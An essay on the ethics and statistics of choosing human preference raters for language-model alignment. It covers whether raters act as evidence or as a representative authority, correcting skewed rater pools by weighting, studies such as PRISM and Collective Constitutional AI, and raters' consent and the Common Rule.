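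It matters whether raters decide together. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT had only one judge. Even if the company had drawn its contractors by lot, they would have been something like a parliament whose members each pass different laws alone, with the reward model used afterwards to estimate what the whole parliament would have wanted. A developer that took the idea of a mini-legislature seriously would probably have to put the same contested question to many raters.

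The condition about consent raises a different problem, because raters answer to the developer and work inside a process it designed. They could still have authority over the developer. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the governments themselves. A developer could likewise choose the questions and the voting rule, and then not interfere with the vote.

Developers have rarely gone that far. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* reviews several projects that gathered the views of under-represented groups or the wider public and finds them all consultative, because participants had no power over the final model. In one project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a version of Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic later adopted one principle the public voted for, but acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own.

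The developer's consent also can't be the only source of raters' authority. If it were, a developer could avoid answering to raters by never granting them authority. Kings often agreed to parliaments reluctantly, but we don't usually think their subjects had no claim to representation before that. Coyne himself thinks developers should seek binding input on politically controversial questions because these decisions affect the community. So the developer's duty to consent, if it has one, comes from the public's claim and not from anything about raters.

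### Why screening for agreement is incompatible with authority

A developer can't treat raters as a mini-legislature and also select them for agreeing with its staff, a combination Coyne calls "flatly inconsistent". Raters have authority because they represent the public independently of what the developer wants. If the developer draws 1,000 people by lot and keeps the 300 who agree with its researchers most often, those 300 represent only the part of the public that already agreed with the researchers, and they will vote for what the developer was going to do anyway.

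Training raters on worked examples until they give the expected answers has the same effect, and so does overruling them when they don't. Coyne also thinks developers shouldn't judge a mini-legislature by how often its members agree, since a panel that represents a divided public will be divided too.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random. A developer could treat a panel's judgments the same way, as long as it doesn't use its own opinion to decide which members were right.

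Some methods that Coyne counts under the authority model seem to stop short of this. One is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. It models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose which groups should decide a case, and in what proportions. This makes the choice visible, which is better than hiding it in an average, but a jury chosen by the developer is not very independent, even if the choice is made openly.

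### Duties that run to the public

If the authority model is right, raters are representatives, and the developer owes many of its duties to the people they represent. It owes the public an honest lottery, and it must carry out the panel's decisions and disclose them. A developer that quietly ignores a decision mainly wrongs the public. If it promised the raters that it would follow their decision, they have a complaint too, but theirs is about wasted time.

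Raters would gain some protections from the role. They would need enough time and information to decide well, and assurance that they won't lose their next task for disagreeing with the developer. But these protections exist largely for other people's sake. Members of many parliaments can't be sued for what they say in a debate, mainly because voters need representatives who can speak freely.

It isn't obvious who could enforce the duties that raters would take on as representatives. According to Greene, Guerrero separates moral accountability from political accountability and thinks that people chosen by lot can be as morally accountable as elected politicians. Greene replies that political accountability often encourages moral accountability. The problem is harder to solve with raters, because users can't remove a rater who decides carelessly or for a bribe. The developer can, but if it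 may also remove raters for their opinions, they lose the independence that gave them authority.

A partial solution would be to let an outside body remove raters for misconduct, but never for how they voted. That arrangement is reasonable for a legislature, but very different from an ordinary data-labelling contract.

Guerrero also thinks that people chosen by lot needn't feel bound to give special weight to their own group, as an elected member of a minority might feel. They owe their position to nobody, so they are free to do what seems best for everyone. If he is right, a developer that recruits a Nigerian rater by lot shouldn't ask her to answer on behalf of Nigerians. She would be there as one member of the public, as free as the other raters to use her own judgment.

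### Whether raters have values to represent

All this assumes that raters have views for the model to reflect. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that often they may not. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion and replies out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

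Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored the answers models gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers reasoned that someone with a real preference should give similar scores when the same question comes up again.

PRISM contains 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Researchers judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be the result of confusion or inattention, and only one to reflect a real but unsettled view.

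PluriHarms compared the harm scores that annotators gave to prompts asking for the same thing in different words. The annotators were mostly consistent, with 70.8% of the pairs of scores within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 and gave a reworded version 0.

In a different test, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they compared the spread of scores within a theme with the spread of a random selection of that annotator's scores. Annotators whose scores varied less within themes counted as more consistent. When they removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings differed by about 13 points on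 the 100-point scale, with the more consistent annotators judging prompts more harmful.

Those 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent annotators, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift that filtering produces. Removing one of two equal groups would move the overall average by only about half as much. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who considers each request in detail may spread her scores more widely than one who gives everything about weapons 95, and so count as less consistent. She would probably also seem more lenient, because she gives the milder requests low scores.

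Ghafouri and colleagues limit their claim in several ways. They think raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They selected the PRISM cases for their inconsistency, so those cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. The comparison of wordings used only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in meaning, and one researcher decided how the prompts in each pair should compare. They could not observe what annotators were thinking, and a real but unstable preference can look just like a non-attitude. They also leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

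The PRISM cases are weaker evidence against representation than they first appear. Eighteen of the 44 involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. Only four involved moral or political questions, and the researchers classed none of those four as non-attitudes. People unsurprisingly have no settled view on how good a reply to "Hello" is, and they don't need a representative body to decide it.

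Still, the results complicate some of the arguments above. Goodin assumed that people with no stake in a question would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. If the measure of consistency is sound, unstable ratings don't cancel out, because they lean toward leniency. The results also mean that a developer can't treat a filter for consistency as neutral quality control, because the filter may leave a panel that is stricter than the public, even if the developer never checks whether raters agree with its staff. The developer couldn't easily avoid the problem when recruiting either, since the annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

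Unstable ratings don't show that raters lack standing. Converse's respondents kept their right to vote, and the developer's rules about graphic content can still harm a person who has no opinion on them. Unstable ratings do cast doubt on the claim that a pool of raters expresses the public's values, because the public may not have formed any on some questions.

Guerrero's legislators would have a chance to form considered judgments. In the plan that Boston Review describes, members serve for three years, hear from experts and people with a stake in the issue, and debate before they vote. A rater usually compares two answers alone and moves on to the next task. To get considered judgments from a mini-legislature, a developer would have to pay for a similar process, at least on the most contested questions. It would also have to decide who briefs the members. Boston Review raises the concern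 that powerful interests could capture the experts in Guerrero's system, and that concern would be greater if the developer chose them.

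## Whether rater pools must be representative, and of whom

Critics who call a rater pool unrepresentative assume that raters should reflect someone other than the developer. Coyne's three models differ on whom raters should reflect, and therefore on whom the developer should recruit.

| Model | Whom to recruit | What disagreement among raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Someone has misread what the developer wants |
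| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | A sample of the community, or people who know its views well | The community is divided |
| Authority | People drawn at random, or so that they represent the public | Members of the panel want different things |

### Evidence about facts and evidence about opinion

On the evidence model, a rater's judgment gives the developer a reason to believe something it might otherwise have missed. Coyne separates judgments about facts, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine, from judgments about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find it offensive when a model repeats a slur from a song. The correct answer depends on what the community thinks only in the second case.

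The developer should recruit people who know the subject to rate factual answers, and a representative pool can make the ratings less accurate. Suppose each member of the public has a 55% chance of judging a medical answer correctly, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and the majority of about 160 people would be as reliable as one pharmacist who is right 90% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority of those 160 will be wrong about 90% of the time, and adding more people will make a wrong majority more likely.

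When raters are asked for their opinions, the developer wants to know how they divide. If 70% of a community finds a phrase offensive, Coyne recommends training on the percentage rather than on the majority's verdict. As with a mini-legislature, he advises against checking these raters by how often they agree with each other or with the developer's own answers.

A developer that wants to know what a community thinks needs a representative pool for the same reason a polling company does. The people who answer a poll don't gain a say in what the government does next, and others could have taken their place. Coyne allows that a few people might be unusually good at detecting their community's views. A developer that found five of them could dismiss its other raters, and so could one that had bought a good national survey. Neither would be taking away a right to decide, because the raters had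 only been supplying information. On the authority model, raters do have that right, so a developer could not replace the panel with an accurate forecast of its votes, just as a government could not cancel an election because the polls were accurate.

Only a minority of the early comparisons were openly about opinions. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors labelled 7.7% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies Anthropic's 2022 data as mostly factual, while Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta, has more about morals and relationships. These labels probably understate how much depends on taste. A wedding speech wouldn't be labelled as a moral question, but raters may disagree sharply about its jokes. Still, a developer doesn't need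 a cross-section of the public to check whether a summary matches the article.

### Representative and diverse pools

In Coyne's terms, a pool is representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's, and diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences. A small pool can't easily be both. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 40 people, about as many as the raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, has a 67% chance of including nobody from that group.

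Diversity matters more when the developer is looking for harms. Coyne appeals to standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know. A wheelchair user, for example, may be the only rater to notice that a suggested walking route includes stairs. One such rater may be enough, whatever share of the population uses a wheelchair, as long as the developer doesn't let the other raters outvote her. Giving extra weight to raters from a minority group would make the verdict less representative, but Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a developer may want to do so when a text disproportionately affects that group.

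A developer can get some of both by recruiting small groups in greater proportion than their share of the population, then giving each member's ratings less weight on questions of general opinion.

### How a skewed pool can reverse a preference

Suppose people in group X prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and people in group Y prefer A 30% of the time. Group X makes up 80% of the rater pool but only 30% of the population. The share of judgments in favour of A, and the reward gap that fits it, are then:

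Pool: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ +0.85

Population: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

The reward model scores A higher, although the population leans towards B. Training can then turn a moderate error into a large one. With idealised training and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the model would give A almost always under the pool's reward gap, but only about 12% of the time under the population's.

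Survey researchers correct for skewed samples by weighting each response by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here each X rater counts as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of a person and each Y rater as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 people. In a pool of 100, 64 of the 80 X raters and 6 of the 20 Y raters choose A, which gives 24 and 21 weighted votes. The total is 45 out of 100, the same as in the population. A developer can apply these weights to each comparison when it fits the reward model.

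The correction makes the result less certain, because it now depends mostly on 20 people. By Kish's formula, a common approximation in survey statistics, the 100 weighted raters provide about as much information as 39 people drawn at random. If the pool had only two Y raters, each would count as 35 people, and if it had none, weighting could not correct for their absence.

The original error equals the difference in group X's share (80% minus 30%) multiplied by the difference in opinion between the groups (also 80% minus 30%), which is 25 percentage points. If the groups agreed, even a badly skewed pool would give the right answer.

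### What weighting cannot correct

Weighting requires a record of who made each judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI both surveyed their raters anonymously, so the survey answers can't be matched to individual comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) also lists Anthropic's published dataset among those that don't separate judgments by rater.

Even with good records, the raters from a group may differ from the rest of it. A Bangladeshi graduate who freelances in English may have little in common with a Bangladeshi farmer, and giving her ratings 3.5 times the weight does not bring her views any closer to his.

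Weighting also can't recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. No matter how carefully the developer selected the raters, they can't choose a faith-based reply if the model writes only secular ones.

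To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values.

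Zhang and colleagues also tried to train models towards particular values using answers like these, and mostly failed. An AI judge picked the preferred answers, so inconsistent raters did not cause the failures. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the new sets expressed the intended value better than the original models about 70–90% of the time, up from close to half with the earlier sets. Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

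The format of the question also limits what weighting can do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that choices between two answers hide differences between people even when the dataset keeps every rater's label. In the paper's example, group X might slightly prefer A while most of group Y finds it insulting, and the weighted result would still be 45 to 55. When raters have no real preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues suspect is common, there is no opinion to weight. They argue that developers need to establish what a rating measures before deciding how to combine ratings.

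Finally, even with a perfectly representative pool, the result can depend on which voting rule the developer chooses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same rankings.

### Who the raters were

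In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers wrote that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect, and reported that their own labelers were more likely to be White and American.

Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, about half identified as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American (about three people). Three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues called the rating team "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. They had kept it small to stay in close contact with the contractors. They also said that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, which is an obstacle for a developer that hires raters as workers.

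In a 2022 Anthropic project described by Bai and colleagues, 115 general crowdworkers answered a survey. Of these, 82% were White and one was Hispanic, when Hispanic people made up about 19% of the US population. A second survey covered 28 "select" workers, who regularly received priority tasks. Of these, 68% were White and none was over 54.

Surveys like these describe who is in the rater pool, but a reward model is trained on the pool's comparisons, and some raters supply many more of these than others. About half of the select workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork, yet the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers tended to take on more work, and that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations. A developer could therefore recruit a representative pool and still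 collect unrepresentative data.

*LaMDA* (2022), on a chatbot model Google built, also reports a skew. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers, and the paper proposes broader recruiting or statistical estimation as remedies.

These figures are old, but newer ones are hard to find. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about OpenAI's annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments still come from very small pools, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation.

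### How much the pool changes the model

The best-known attempt to recruit more widely is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to some of 21 language models and scored the answers. The dataset includes samples chosen to match the UK and US censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. The full dataset still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone took part in English.

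Participants mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This fits the distinction between facts and opinions, although people who agree that accuracy matters can still disagree about what is accurate.

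Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 White people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but left non-White people worse off.

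The result for White groups weakens the case for representative pools based on average satisfaction, because the all-White pool did better on that measure. Defenders have to argue instead that minorities shouldn't be made worse off to raise the average. No pool could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the times they saw it. The simulation is also limited as evidence about raters, because the groups chose between finished models and nobody trained a new one on their ratings.

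Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on the ratings of liberals rather than conservatives, or of White rather than Black participants, raised scores for emotional awareness by nearly 5 points.

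The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect on toxicity. They compared several methods, using the same kind of score, where a more negative number means a greater reduction in toxicity:

| How the developer handles disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
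| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more views makes models safer, but the first conclusion is better supported. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average, like a majority vote, hides who disagreed. Majority voting may have done worse partly because it discards how strongly people feel. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 3, 3 and 5 out of 5, the majority rating is 3, while the average rounds to 4.

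The amount of data may also explain some of the difference. The raters supplied 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one label per answer. Averaging also left one label per answer, so quantity can't explain everything. A pool much stricter than the public could also lower toxicity, so lower toxicity doesn't show that the models reflect the public's judgments.

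Members of the same demographic group also differed considerably in their judgments of toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44. Weighting by gender or ethnicity therefore corrects only the part of a pool's skew that is related to those traits.

An unrepresentative rater pool sometimes needs little correction. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario judged which of two actions was preferable. Their tendency to favour actions showing a particular trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded, though the paper recommends larger and more varied samples. A developer can't assume it knows whether demographics matter for a given question, but it can find out by asking a varied group of people the same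 question. This requires paying for more than one judgment per comparison.

### Which population

In the worked example, A wins whenever group X makes up more than 40% of the population. If X is 30% of the world but 60% of the developer's users, a pool that represents the world will favour B, a pool that represents the users will favour A, and the developer could call either one representative.

Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. The developer would choose a smaller group whose feedback leads to roughly the same result as asking everyone. It could select this group the way organisers select citizens' assemblies, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Both methods work well once someone has chosen the population, but a general-purpose chatbot affects people almost everywhere, and no developer has a list of them.

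Choosing a representative sample involves many decisions, even within one country. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools didn't cover it. The researchers also screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data. The participants were therefore American adults who already knew something about the technology, though the rules could also matter to people who didn't.

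Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered unusable, then ranked the remaining 275 by "group-aware consensus". To score a statement, an algorithm sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote, then multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with the statement.

If groups X and Y were such groups and the statement were "the chatbot should give answer A", its score would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, well below the experiment's effective threshold of about 0.72. The groups' sizes don't affect the score, so the developer wouldn't need to know whether X was 30% or 80% of the population. Scoring statements this way protects small groups from large ones, but it also excludes the most divisive proposals. The developer's existing policy, or whatever the model happens to do, then determines how the chatbot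 handles those questions.

Huang and colleagues found that a model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. They had no direct measure of how closely the first model followed the public's rules. OpenAI's 2025 consultation on its Model Spec had about as many participants as theirs but drew them from around the world, so each represented many more people.

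Developers could avoid choosing one population by offering several models, or one that adapts to different groups. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this but noted that such models might still affect the rest of society. For instance, a chatbot tuned to landlords' preferences may write letters to tenants.

### Experts and cost

The case for expert raters is strongest where a question has a right answer and most people don't know it. Experts can also write an answer themselves instead of choosing the less bad of two. This helps when the candidate answers are too alike, since an expert can supply one that the models never would. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which the preferred answer came from an expert in 91% of 5,386 pairs.

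But expertise is narrow. A pharmacist may know whether a dose is lethal without being an authority on whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate tasks with different raters. Pharmacists could check the dose, people with a terminal illness could look for harms that others would miss, and a sample of the public could judge whether the tone is acceptable. He concedes that this takes more computing power and that someone must still decide how much each task counts. That decision is partly about values, so expertise alone isn't enough to settle it.

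Cost is a serious objection to having a representative panel judge every comparison, but a weaker one to having it judge only contested questions. If 7.7% of the roughly 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinions, there were about 2,600 such prompts. Having ten people rank the answers to each of these, instead of one, would have added around 23,000 rankings to the original 33,000. That is a large increase for a research project, but probably manageable for a company with a billion users. Small developers have a better excuse for not doing this, and they affect fewer people.

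### Who has the complaint

Suppose a developer recruits the skewed pool from the worked example and releases the model to the whole population. The X raters have no complaint, since they got the work and their views counted for more than their share. The Y raters do have one, but they share it with everyone else in group Y, including people who have never rated anything. Someone the developer refused to hire as a rater because of her ethnicity has a different complaint, about discrimination, which she would have whatever the job was.

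Coyne describes two ways an unrepresentative pool can wrong the people it leaves out. When the developer wants evidence about a community's views, leaving a group out can be a representational harm, like the absence of minorities from politics or art. When the developer wants evidence about facts, such as whether something is harmful, leaving a group out can be an epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as sources of knowledge. In both cases, the people with the main complaint are outside the pool.

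A rater pool can be skewed without wronging anyone. A church that builds a chatbot for its own members can hire only believers to rate it, and atheists have no grounds to object. Objections to a skewed pool get stronger as the model's answers affect more people, and stronger still if the developer advertises the model as reflecting "human values" in general.

People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether developers would owe a representative pool if it made no difference to the resulting model. If groups X and Y both preferred A 80% of the time, a pool made up entirely of X would produce the same model as a perfect sample. On the evidence model, the developer could then stop recruiting Y raters without losing anything. On the authority model, it would still have to recruit them, because a panel drawn only from X has no right to decide for Y, even if Y would have decided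 the same way. Kirk and colleagues take a similar view when they write that participation can be valuable in itself, as an act of justice.

Even that argument concerns what group Y is owed as part of the public. If raters were only contracted workers, members of Y could still object to a model that ignored their views, and the developer could address the objection by hiring different raters.

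## What raters would have to be told and agree to

However a developer chooses its raters, it needs their agreement. Agreeing to do a task for pay is different from agreeing to have one's values shape a system that other people will use, and a rater can agree to the first while knowing nothing about the second.

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, none of whom they describe as a preference rater. A woman they call Katie used to label data on Mechanical Turk. She began to have doubts when a job involved tagging photographs of border crossings, because she realised that clients could use her work for purposes she opposed. Better pay wouldn't have answered her complaint, because she had agreed to tag photographs but had no say in what the tags were for.

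### The task and the role

Consent permits acts that would otherwise wrong a person, such as surgery. A rater who consents to a task lets the developer direct her time and perhaps show her upsetting text. It is less clear what she permits by consenting to the role, since training a model on her choices doesn't injure her.

Most plausibly, people have an interest in choosing which projects they help. A printer may print wedding invitations but refuse a political party's leaflets, though the work is much the same. This interest is probably stronger when the client wants someone's moral judgment as well as her effort. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) argues that researchers should tell participants what they would be contributing to, because many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems.

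The two kinds of consent require different information:

| | To agree to the task | To agree to the role |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What she has to compare, and by what standard | Whether her choices will train a model, test one, or both |
| Client | Who pays her | Which developer will use her judgments |
| Combining judgments | Whether disagreeing with others can cost her work | Whether the developer averages her choices, lets others outvote them or discards them |
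| Use of the model | Little or nothing | What kinds of product it will go into, and which uses the developer rules out |
| Refusal | Which tasks she can skip because they are upsetting | Which tasks she can skip because she objects to their purpose |
| Withdrawal | How to stop and collect her pay | What happens to her past judgments if she changes her mind |

Raters don't need to study the mathematics to understand how a developer combines their judgments. The developer could explain in one sentence the surprising fact that when three in ten raters disagree with the rest, the finished model may almost never answer as that minority wanted.

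The future uses of a model are harder to disclose, because the developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know them all. Medical researchers have the same problem with stored blood. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that the samples were for diabetes research. Scientists later used them to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The tribe sued and won a $700,000 settlement in 2010. A common remedy is broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future studies within stated limits. A developer could similarly describe the likely products and list the uses it won't allow. A line about border enforcement might have been enough for Katie.

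How much of this a rater needs depends on why the developer wants her judgment. On the extension model, she copies the developer's judgment. The developer isn't using her values, so she has much less to consent to. She still has reason to care about the purpose and the client, because she is helping either way. On the authority model, she takes on duties to the public, which she must know about to carry out.

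Authority doesn't always require consent. Courts summon jurors without asking for their consent, though they do tell jurors what a guilty verdict means. So if raters are constituents, that is a stronger reason to tell them about the role than to let them decline it. Their right to decline rests mainly on their freedom, as workers, to choose their work.

### Withdrawal once a model is trained

If a rater withdraws her consent before training, the developer can simply delete her comparisons. After training, the developer would have to refit the reward model without them and repeat the reinforcement learning. If the developer has publicly released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

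Retraining a model without one rater's judgments would usually change very little. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, and one of the 70 withdraws. The share falls to 69 out of 99, and the reward gap falls from ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 to ln(69/30) ≈ 0.83. With idealised training and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the odds in favour of A fall from about 4,800 to 1 to about 4,100 to 1, so the model still gives A almost every time. The rater's wish to dissociate herself from the model deserves some respect, but it probably doesn't justify retraining. A reasonable rule would let raters withdraw their judgments from a model until a stated date, and after that only from later models.

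When many raters withdraw at once, the results can suffer, especially the representation of a small group. In the skewed pool of 80 X raters and 20 Y raters, the weighted pool was equivalent to about 39 people drawn at random. If ten of the Y raters withdraw, each of the other ten has to count as 6.3 people, and the remaining 90 raters are equivalent to about 20 people drawn at random.

Existing policies mostly concern personal data. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contributors to its platforms, including Outlier, where people rank models' answers. Depending on where they live, contributors may have the right to have their personal information deleted, and they can withdraw any consent they gave. But the company uses their information to improve customers' products on the legal ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent, so contributors have none to withdraw,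 though they may be able to object. The section on deletion covers Scale AI's own systems and doesn't mention models that customers have already trained.

Treating raters as constituents would not strengthen their claim to withdraw their ratings after training. A voter can't take back her ballot after the count, and a member of parliament who resigns doesn't undo the laws she voted for. If members of a mini-legislature could remove their votes whenever they disliked the result, the group couldn't settle anything. The right to withdraw fits research participants much better, because they are doing researchers a favour rather than taking part in a decision.

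### When the Common Rule makes a rater a human subject

The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, requires informed consent from many people who take part in research. But it binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, so it may not apply to a company that trains a chatbot with its own money.

Where it does apply, the project must be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and the rater must be a human subject. She is one if a researcher gets information about her through an intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it, or if a researcher obtains or uses private information that identifies her. An exchange of messages counts as an interaction, so the difficult question is usually whether the information is about her.

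Kaushik and colleagues compare two universities' published guidance on what counts as research on human subjects. Whittier College suggested that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University asked only whether the researchers would publish their data and whether they interacted with people or used private information about them. Under this guidance, the same rater could be a human subject at Loyola but not at Whittier.

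On Whittier's narrower reading, which Kaushik and colleagues defend, a rater whose comparison of two recipes is used to train a reward model is not a human subject. She becomes one if researchers randomly give half the raters different instructions and study how their behaviour changes. Kaushik ran such an experiment. One group of crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, and another group earned an extra 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The researchers analysed how the two payment schemes affected what people wrote. The raters in the study by Ali and colleagues, which compared men's and women's toxicity ratings, would also be human subjects on this reading.

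Much of this research could qualify for an exemption, for instance if the tasks are harmless, the participants agree beforehand and the researchers record answers in a way that doesn't identify anyone. But an institutional review board (the committee that checks research ethics at a university or similar body), not the researchers, has to certify that a study qualifies.

Even a full review by an institutional review board would leave out most of what consent to the role requires. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. A board would therefore consider whether the task could distress raters or expose their private information, but not how the model might later treat millions of users.

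### The loophole

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole through which two teams may avoid a review that a single team doing the same work would have needed. The first team collects data from crowdworkers and uses it only to train a model, so it may not need a review. It then releases the data with anonymous worker identifiers, and a second team uses it to study the workers. The second team may not need a review either, because it never dealt with the workers and can't identify them.

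This has happened, apparently without anyone setting out to avoid the rules. Several teams released question-answering and similar datasets with anonymous worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to show that models trained on data from some workers did not generalise to data from others. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

Any check on how the first team treated the workers is lost. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and sorted people's messages by type of offensive language. Kaushik and colleagues point out that someone could use such data to infer which workers were inclined to use particular kinds of abuse, or were good at using them. Anonymity reduces that danger, but it is not evidence that anyone warned the workers about the task.

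To close the loophole, Kaushik and colleagues would extend the rule to researchers who release information about people, as well as those who use or analyse it. That wouldn't stop one team from splitting a project into two studies and keeping the data private, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together. Researchers would then have to say in advance what questions they might use their data to answer, which is difficult when they think of many of them only afterwards.

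Preference data can raise the same problem. A developer needs records of who made each judgment to correct a skewed pool, but those records also let someone else study how the people in a small group answer. A developer that wants a representative pool would therefore also have to ask raters for permission to link their judgments to facts about them.

### How often researchers have reported consent

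Earlier counts suggest that AI researchers seldom mentioned these matters. Shmueli and colleagues, whom Kaushik and colleagues cite, found 703 papers that used crowdsourcing at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one.

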